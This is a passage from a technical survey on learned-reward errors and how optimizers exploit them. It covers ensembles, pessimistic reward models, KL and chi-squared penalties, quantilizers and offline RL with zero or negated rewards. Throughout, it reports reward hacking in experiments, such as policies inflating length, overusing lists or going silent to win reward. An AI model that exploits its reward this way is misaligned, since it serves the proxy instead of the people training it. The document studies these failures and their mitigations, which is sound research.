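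They then gave the learned reward to two offline reinforcement learning algorithms. On eight walking and hand tasks, where 100 is roughly expert level, one algorithm averaged 98.7 with the learned reward and 90.8 with the true one. The other averaged 96.2 and 96.7. But simply copying the recorded actions averaged 95.1, so these tasks hardly test the reward. Three tasks with a robot gripper were more demanding:

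| Task | Copying actions | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Stack cubes | 51.4 | 71.0 |
| Turn a faucet | 20.3 | 51.6 |

Negative sampling gave similar or better results on all three. The researchers picked the best version of each policy by running it in the environment every 10,000 training steps, so these results are not purely offline.

The noise is small, so negative sampling lowers rewards only near the demonstrations. *SR-Reward* warns that state-action pairs far from them can still have inflated rewards and that the method is less suitable for agents that explore. A frozen copy of this reward would therefore be least reliable when an agent practices freely.

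### Treating a reward as evidence

Another approach leaves the reward as it is and reconsiders what it shows about people's wishes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward that someone has written down as evidence only about the environment that its designer had in mind. They assume that a designer with true reward weights $w^*$ picks weights $\tilde w$ with probability

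$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(c\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ holds the average features of the behavior that $\tilde w$ produces in that environment, and $c$ reflects the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every candidate $w^*$. One of their approximations amounts to running maximum-entropy IRL on $c$ imaginary demonstrations with the features $\tilde\phi$.

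Suppose the robot's owner writes a rule that gives a reward of 1 for mopping any floor, and tests it with the study locked. The robot would have behaved the same way in the test whether the true reward for mopping the study was −1, 0 or 1, so the rule doesn't show which value is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst case. It samples several candidate reward functions, scores each state by the lowest value any of them gives it, and picks the trajectory with the highest total. The study then scores −1, so the robot stays in the kitchen.

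They tested this on grid maps where the designer had considered only dirt, grass and a target, but the robot later met lava. In the version closest to reward learning, they fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain, each described by 50 numbers. The fitted reward for lava was arbitrary. A robot that optimized the fitted reward directly often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as one of the familiar terrains, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

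Worst-case planning needs the candidate rewards to share a zero point. Otherwise, a candidate that is 3 points lower than the rest everywhere is the minimum in every state, even though a constant shift doesn't change which behavior is better. Of the reference points tested, the average features of good behavior on the original map worked best.

The caution that makes an agent avoid lava would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), requires only that Bayesian inference over the candidates be feasible, but that is still a strong condition for large neural networks.

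### Ensembles that count disagreement against a behavior

An ensemble is a cheap substitute for a full set of candidate rewards. Averaging five networks removed the worst failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, but an average still lets one network's large error through. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious scores, the minimum over the members and

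$$\text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

Here are three answers scored by five reward models, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | Individual scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks B above A because of one model's error, while the two cautious scores rank A higher. All three scores rank C highest. If C is a bad answer that all five models overrate, none of these formulas can detect the error.

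Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five reward models, which were trained on the same preferences and differed only in random seed. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the true score never declined with either cautious score, but it did decline with the plain mean when labels were noisy. For one reward-model size, the final true score was about 30% higher with ensembles than with the average single model when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

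Reinforcement learning exploits rewards more strongly, and the cautious scores reduced the resulting decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the decline without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when a policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% when the score penalized variance.

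Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three separate output layers reached true scores similar to those of three full networks. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built from small trainable additions throughout the network were more effective than ensembles of separate output layers. One likely reason is that the predictions of networks sharing nearly all their weights can't differ as much.

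### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, accuracy at the largest model size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

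Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-$n$ sampling on the Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by such an ensemble above the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. With reinforcement learning, the larger model's score still fell in many runs that used a single reward model or an ensemble with shared pretraining, but it rarely fell with separate pretraining. However, the larger model had learned from the same preferences and might have shared some of the errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, which had not seen these preferences, showed more exploitation.

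Some reward exploitation persisted even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the answers were lists, both with the ensemble as the reward and with three of its five members individually. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries short and led them to omit numbers, because a vague summary contains less that could be false. Every member rated these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

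Coste and colleagues probably got more favorable results partly because their labels came from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences.

### Training a reward against its own optimizer

Instead of waiting for reward models to disagree, a developer can search for overrated answers and lower their scores. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and train it further to minimize

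$$\big[V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \eta\, L_D(r)$$

$V_r$ is the average score under reward $r$, $\pi_r$ is best-of-$n$ sampling with that reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy that imitates the data. At each step, the starting model generates 64 answers, and training lowers the score of the one the reward model rates highest, relative to the reference policy's answers. The second term, which is $\eta$ times the loss on the recorded preferences, counteracts this change if those preferences support the high score. The guarantee covers best-of-$n$ policies that the data cover well, provided the true reward belongs to the model class.

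They used 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger language model judged the results against human summaries. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. For PPO, it depended on whether they also penalized KL divergence:

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
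| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Training on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty prevented a collapse, but scored only 0.6 points higher than training on the ordinary reward with the usual penalty. On this task, the pessimistic reward therefore mostly substitutes for the KL penalty. The gain was larger on a second task, writing positive movie reviews, where training on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty scored 98.3 and training on the ordinary reward with the penalty scored 91.8. The judge had also supplied the training labels for this second task, so its score was the true reward.

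The PPO result is also surprising. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model that writes the answers, but the PPO policy ended at 114. Most of its answers were probably unlike any whose scores the training had lowered. The corrections must have carried over to those answers, but neither the theory nor the experiment shows when that will happen. Bukharin and colleagues' targeted search for overrated answers suggests that a stronger optimizer could find errors that 64 samples miss.

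### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

All of these penalties depend on an estimate of where the reward is unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes a policy toward those distant cases.

The problem remains even if disagreement does grow with distance. Suppose five reward models have learned to add an average of 0.010 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between models, but readers stop benefiting after 100 extra words. At 1,000 extra words, the average bonus is 10 and the variance is 1. Subtracting half the variance as a penalty leaves 9.5, compared with about 1 at 100 extra words. The penalized bonus keeps rising until 10,000 extra words because the models' shared error grows faster than their disagreement.

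A penalty based on a learned measure of familiarity can fail too, as Tien and colleagues' discriminator did. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend estimates that explicitly represent distance from the preference data. A penalty based on that distance could lower the scores of the overlong answers even when every reward model scores them highly, but it would also penalize good behavior that is missing from the data.

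## Keeping the policy close to demonstrated behavior

A developer can also leave the learned reward unchanged and restrict the policy, which doesn't require estimating where the reward is wrong. This approach relies on the reward being roughly right about behavior that occurs in the data, and it penalizes other behavior.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_0$. For a robot, the reference is the behavior policy or an imitation of it. For a language model, it is the model before reinforcement learning. In a single decision, the optimizer maximizes

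$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$$

To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence. The objective becomes

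$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The choice of $\pi$ doesn't affect $\beta \log Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each action reweighted by the exponential of its learned reward divided by $\beta$. In Bayesian terms, the reference policy is a prior and the exponentiated reward is evidence. When the learned reward overrates an action, it provides false evidence for that action, and a smaller $\beta$ gives that evidence more weight.

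Suppose the mopping robot's reference policy chooses the kitchen 999 times out of 1,000 and the study once. The learned rewards are 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the study, while the true rewards are 1 and −1:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of study mopping | KL divergence | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
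| 0.15 | 44.0% | 2.36 | 1.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 6.43 | 1.96 | −0.91 |

The rare action takes over within a narrow range of $\beta$, with no warning sign in the learned reward. A policy that always mops the study has a divergence of only $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, and for a one-in-a-million action the divergence is 13.8. An action a thousand times rarer therefore needs only twice the excess reward to take over at the same $\beta$.

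### Sampling from the best demonstrated behavior

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use the learned reward only to rank actions, so the size of an error in that reward doesn't matter. *When to use quantilization* defines a $q$-quantilizer as an agent that picks a random action from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, ranked by the explicit reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

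Cutting the distribution down to its top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most $1/q$. For any harm $c(a) \ge 0$, including harm that nobody thought to measure,

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q} \quad\text{for every } a$$

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose one of 1,000 recorded cleaning runs ruined the owner's papers, a harm of 100, and the learned reward ranks that run first. The average harm across the recorded runs is 0.1. A robot that maximizes the learned reward repeats the bad run every time, so its average harm is 100. A robot that samples from the top 10% of runs repeats it once in 100 runs, so its average harm is 1, ten times the recorded average.

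The same inequality guarantees, before optimization starts, that the concentrability coefficient will be at most $1/q$, much as best-of-$n$ sampling caps it at $n$. A held-out error of $\varepsilon$ can then grow to at most $\varepsilon/q$ on the optimized policy. This bound requires the quantilizer to rank whole runs. If it instead picks from the top half of the actions at each of 20 steps, some runs can become about a million times more likely.

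The bound on harm is also uninformative when the demonstrators often cause large hidden effects. According to *when to use quantilization*, the original setting assumes that anything the explicit reward omits can only be a loss. If the recorded actions had hidden effects of +100 and −100 equally often, the effects would cancel on average, but the top fraction might contain only the harmful actions. Counting only the harms gives an average recorded harm of 50 and a bound of $50/q$, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

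### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the learned reward has heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Wealth is an example, because a few people own thousands of times the average.

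Raising the probability of a rare event from $b$ to $p$ requires a divergence of about $p\log(p/b)$. If the event has a learned reward of $x$, this raises the expected learned reward by about $px$. When the learned reward has a heavy tail, $x$ can grow much faster than $\log(1/b)$ as events get rarer, so extreme events give more reward for the same divergence.

For example, suppose the error in the learned reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. A policy can mostly copy the reference but produce answers with errors above some threshold more often:

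| Error threshold | Usual probability | New probability | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 |
| $10^9$ | $10^{-27}$ | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The learned reward grows without limit while the divergence approaches zero. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true reward can improve by at most 0.000001 in the last row, because the policy is otherwise unchanged. Kwa and colleagues expect a fixed cap on the divergence to fail too. They argue that with heavy tails, an optimizer gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from keeping its other answers good.

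Light-tailed errors are different, at least when they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the true reward also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and only mediocre outcomes, those between −1 and 1, receive normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest learned scores then come mostly from mediocre outcomes with large positive noise, and as the required score rises, the expected true reward falls to the overall average of 0.

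They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores were approximately normally distributed for the first model on 30,000 random token sequences, and for the second on 16,000 sequences written by a language model. It was unclear whether the second model's scores on random sequences had heavy tails. A targeted search found a sequence that scored about 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but a language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this sequence as 1% of its answers would have a divergence of 13.35 from the language model and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

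This failure is therefore possible, but nobody has shown it in an ordinary reward model, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues attribute the falling true scores in earlier experiments mainly to errors that depend on the true reward. They also note that training might not find the policies in their proof, and that a bounded reward prevents the failure. But bounding a reward can introduce another error. For instance, clipping a trading program's rewards can make a huge loss count no more than a large one.

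### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behavior much more heavily:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\Big)$$

A policy that always takes a one-in-a-thousand action has a chi-squared divergence of 999. For a one-in-a-million action, the chi-squared divergence rises to 999,999, while the KL divergence only doubles. The three heavy-tailed policies above have chi-squared divergences of about $10^5$, $10^{10}$ and $10^{15}$, so a chi-squared penalty would rule them out.

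An inequality explains why this works. Let $X(a)$ be the error of the learned reward on action $a$, with average $\bar X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$ under the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \bar X = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\Big)\big(X(a) - \bar X\big) \le \sigma_X \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The new policy's average error can therefore exceed the reference policy's by at most $\sigma_X\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors with finite variance.

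The penalty also changes the form of the best policy. Subtracting $\beta\chi^2$ from the learned reward multiplies each action's probability by a factor that is linear in its reward, or by zero if the reward is too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, the robot in the first table would mop the study in 0.6% of decisions instead of 95.7%, although the weights of the two penalties aren't directly comparable. The growth in an action's odds is a more meaningful comparison. Under a KL penalty, doubling the action's excess reward squares the factor by which its odds grow, while under a chi-squared penalty the growth is roughly proportional to the excess.

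Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, connect the chi-squared penalty to coverage. They measure how well data cover a policy by the average of $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ over the policy's own actions. This average equals $1 + \chi^2$, so a chi-squared penalty directly penalizes poor coverage. They argue that standard methods with a KL penalty can still need data that cover every policy the optimizer might choose.

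Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm in the implicit reward with a function that combines chi-squared and KL penalties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data covers the policy one wishes to match. A simpler method, which adds a term to DPO that rewards imitation of the reference policy, lacks this guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Huang and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for language models. But for general preferences, which may not follow from any reward, they prove that covering one good policy isn't enough.

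### Small changes of action, large changes of state

Most KL penalties compare the actions that two policies choose in the same state. Suppose a mopping robot leaves the floor one unit drier after each pass if it wrings out its mop first, and one unit wetter if it doesn't. The reference policy wrings the mop half the time, while a new policy does so 40% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02 per pass, but after 100 passes, the floor is at least 20 units wetter than when it started 54% of the time under the new policy, compared with 3% under the reference.

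Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same effect in a simulator of diabetes patients. The reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which cover the states a policy reaches as well as its actions.

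They prove a guarantee for this penalty. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let $r$ be their correlation there. The learned reward then equals $r$ times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1 - r^2$. Applying the inequality for $X$ to this error gives

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{learned gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

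where $\chi^2$ now compares the two occupancy measures. With $r = 0.9$, a learned gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of about 0.7 if $\chi^2$ is 4. If it is 16, the same learned gain guarantees nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee of this kind.

Their experiments cover four control tasks with faulty rewards, which are hand-written and not fitted to data. The table shows the median true return over five seeds for the best penalty weight:

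| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in every task. But choosing the best weight requires the true return, so a developer without it should expect smaller gains.

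Laidlaw and colleagues use a discriminator to estimate the divergence between occupancy measures, because no formula gives it directly. Tien and colleagues' frozen discriminator made exploitation worse, but Laidlaw and colleagues keep training theirs on the policy's current behavior, so later updates can correct its mistakes.

For a language model that writes a single answer, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where an early choice affects what the model encounters later.

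### Closeness to an imitator

KL and chi-squared penalties are infinite if the policy does anything that the reference never does. Total variation distance lacks this useful property. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that if a developer limits this distance, only actions that are optimal for the reward being optimized become more likely. For example, a limit of 0.1 lets the robot put up to 10% of its probability on an action that its owner would never take.

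Even a KL penalty protects only against actions the reference never takes, and the reference is usually a learned imitation of trusted people. Suppose the owner never mops the study, but an imitator fitted to a finite log gives mopping it a probability of 0.1%. The imitation is excellent, since the divergence of the owner from the imitator is only 0.001. But a robot that copies the imitator exactly, with zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from the owner because it sometimes mops the study.

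Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives simpler ones more weight. For any explanation of the owner's behavior, there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, such as the opening of a third room, and predicts reward-maximizing behavior from then on. Both fit the demonstrations equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the weight of the first.

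A robot can then wait for the event and maximize its reward, with a total KL divergence of at most $\log 2^{20} \approx 13.9$ over the rest of its lifetime. More demonstrations raise this bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the bound grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model that served as both the reference and a simulated student. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Each conversation was 256 tokens long and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5.

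Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the beginning, because once a conversation contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. The teacher with a budget of 10 also moved toward silence, but less successfully. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from the imitator. A language-model judge preferred the original model's conversations 84.7% of the time against the smaller budget and 88.7% against the larger one.

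In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior that an imitator fails to rule out. The general result also depends on reward-maximizing behavior usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't test.

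One proposed remedy is the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models put the probability of mopping the study at 0.2%, 0.1% and 0%, and the probability of mopping the kitchen at 99.8%, 99.9% and 100%. The imitator uses 0% for the study and 99.8% for the kitchen, and it asks the owner for help with the remaining probability of 0.2%.

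If the true demonstrator is among the models, these probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's own. A policy then diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as it does from the demonstrator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. However, the exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ordinary ensemble as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. The exact method also needs a person to answer requests for help, so a fixed dataset isn't enough.

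### Pessimism inside inverse reinforcement learning

Staying close to demonstrations can also make IRL faster. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tree where the expert always turns left. A candidate reward may wrongly give a point to any one of the tree's exponentially many endpoints. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm might have to explore the entire tree to find that point, and the next reward update would then remove it.

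Wu and colleagues replace that algorithm with an offline one, which gives low values to actions missing from the data. Their method still runs the policy in the environment after each update and adds the results to the expert data, so the policy can also learn to recover from its own mistakes.

Each algorithm was scored by the number of iterations it needed to reach 90% of the expert's performance and stay there for five in a row. Compared with the ordinary algorithm, a common offline algorithm called conservative Q-learning reduced the average from 148 to 99 in Hopper, 92 to 48 in HalfCheetah, 597 to 107 in Walker2d and 113 to 52 in Ant. Across four offline algorithms and four tasks, 14 of the 16 averages were lower than with the ordinary algorithm. In a maze, conservative Q-learning reached 97% of the expert's performance, while copying the expert's actions reached 74% and the ordinary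 algorithm 21%. In HalfCheetah, when random actions replaced 1% of the policy's choices, conservative Q-learning reached 107%, copying 78% and the ordinary algorithm 100%.

These results are mainly about how much search is needed, because training kept updating the reward and corrected it where the policy went. They don't show that pessimism makes a frozen reward safe. Wu and colleagues also warn that staying close to the demonstrated behavior may be the wrong approach when the learner can't behave as the expert does and has to reach the same goal in a different way.

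### The price of staying close

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. That same year, Laidlaw and colleagues optimized a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared one. In Xu and colleagues' 2025 summarization runs, dropping the penalty was disastrous with an ordinary reward but not with one trained to be pessimistic. The penalty therefore seems dispensable only when something else limits exploitation, such as a more cautious reward or a task like mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and no learned reward is needed.

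The penalties also limit how much a policy can improve. Suppose the quality of demonstrated runs follows a normal distribution and the learned reward ranks them perfectly. Sampling from the top 10% then gives an average quality 1.75 standard deviations above the demonstrators' average. The top 1% gives 2.67 and the top 0.1% gives 3.37. Each tenfold narrowing multiplies the permitted harm by ten but adds less improvement than the one before.

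How much improvement is lost by staying close to the reference policy depends on how good the reference already is. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose and traffic tasks, the chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11%, because the policy trained on the true reward was far better than anything near the reference. If an action never occurs under the reference policy, taking it makes the KL or chi-squared divergence infinite, so the penalty rules it out. A robot whose owner never moved the chairs while mopping will never clean under them, even if the learned reward correctly values a clean floor there.

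## When offline training succeeds with a wrong reward

Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behavior. With some datasets, this restriction influences the policy so much more than the reward does that the policy can perform well even if every recorded reward is zero, random or the opposite of the true one.

### Replacing rewards with a constant

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this while looking for tasks on which to test learned rewards. They took datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, and replaced every recorded reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They then trained policies with four offline algorithms. These are the returns for one of them, advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three seeds:

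| Task and data | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

"Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "random" data from one that acts at random. In Hopper, training with the constant reward produced a slightly better policy than training with the true reward. In the mazes, policies trained with either replacement reward did about as badly as a random policy. The maze data show an agent traveling between randomly chosen places, so they don't indicate which place is the goal.

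The algorithm partly explains why training can succeed with a wrong reward. Advantage-weighted regression copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better returns than usual. When all rewards are zero, every action gets the same weight, so the method simply copies the data. A positive constant reward favors actions after which the episode lasts longer. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so even a constant reward favors staying upright.

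Shin and colleagues conclude that training on expert data often doesn't require a reward, while training on random data or data from many tasks does. But similar scores with the true reward and a constant one can mean that both policies failed. On expert HalfCheetah data, advantage-weighted regression earned 468 with the true reward and 511 with the constant reward. Another algorithm, BEAR, earned 11,329 and 11,269 on the same task, which is much better evidence that the reward was unnecessary. The result also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah data from many stages of training, conservative Q-learning fell from 5,603 with the true reward to 1,145 with the constant reward and −512 when all rewards were set to zero.

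They selected five tasks in which the reward mattered: the two mazes, merging traffic, HalfCheetah with random data, and a robot kitchen. The last two are doubtful choices. The kitchen's rounded score was 0.3 whether training used the true reward or all zeros. HalfCheetah with random data lost 20% by their measure, exactly their threshold. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work, put the same loss at 539% because its formula divided by the true-reward score, which was only 11.

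### New behavior from old recordings

The same researchers also trained policies on rewards learned from simulated preferences over recorded clips. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, policies trained on the learned reward scored 93.6 on Hopper's medium data and 93.5 in the small maze. Policies trained on the constant reward would score about 104 in Hopper and 13 in the maze, so only the maze result shows that the policy learned anything from the preferences.

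The clearest evidence comes from behavior that the recordings never show in full. In an open maze, the data contained only trips between random grid points. One researcher compared short clips and preferred those that fitted a counterclockwise orbit. No clip contained a complete orbit, but the resulting policy circled the maze continuously by joining pieces of different trips. Six participants in a user study then taught nearly the same orbit with their own preferences.

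In another task, a cart moves along a track with a pole attached to it. From 1,000 random recordings of 200 steps each, Shin and colleagues trained separate policies to balance the pole and to swing it in each direction:

| Behavior | Steps in the recordings | Steps under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Swinging clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Swinging counterclockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

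All three policies used the same recordings, so the data alone can't explain why they behave differently.

### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested much worse rewards on a larger scale. They trained about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets, 15 robot-arm datasets from the Meta-World benchmark, and a set of safety tasks. For the D4RL and Meta-World datasets, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Two of their five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The other three are implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, which are popular in practice, and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return instead of explicitly maximizing return.

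The table gives ATAC's scores averaged over ten seeds, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. "Mixed" data come from many stages of training:

| Task and data | Copying actions | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
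| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper's medium data, policies trained on each of the three wrong rewards did better than the policy trained on the true one, and far better than copying. The true reward includes a point for every step the robot stays upright, so the negated reward subtracts a point for each of those steps. Even so, the policy trained on the negated reward stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the policy trained on the true reward.

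The other algorithms gave mixed results. On Walker2d's medium data, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with every reward set to zero. The drop may have come from a change in the data, because Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they used wrong rewards. With the true reward and the same deletion, the score was 2.1. The deletion can also raise scores. On Hopper's random data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward, 18.8 with the true reward after the deletion, and 22.6 with zero rewards.

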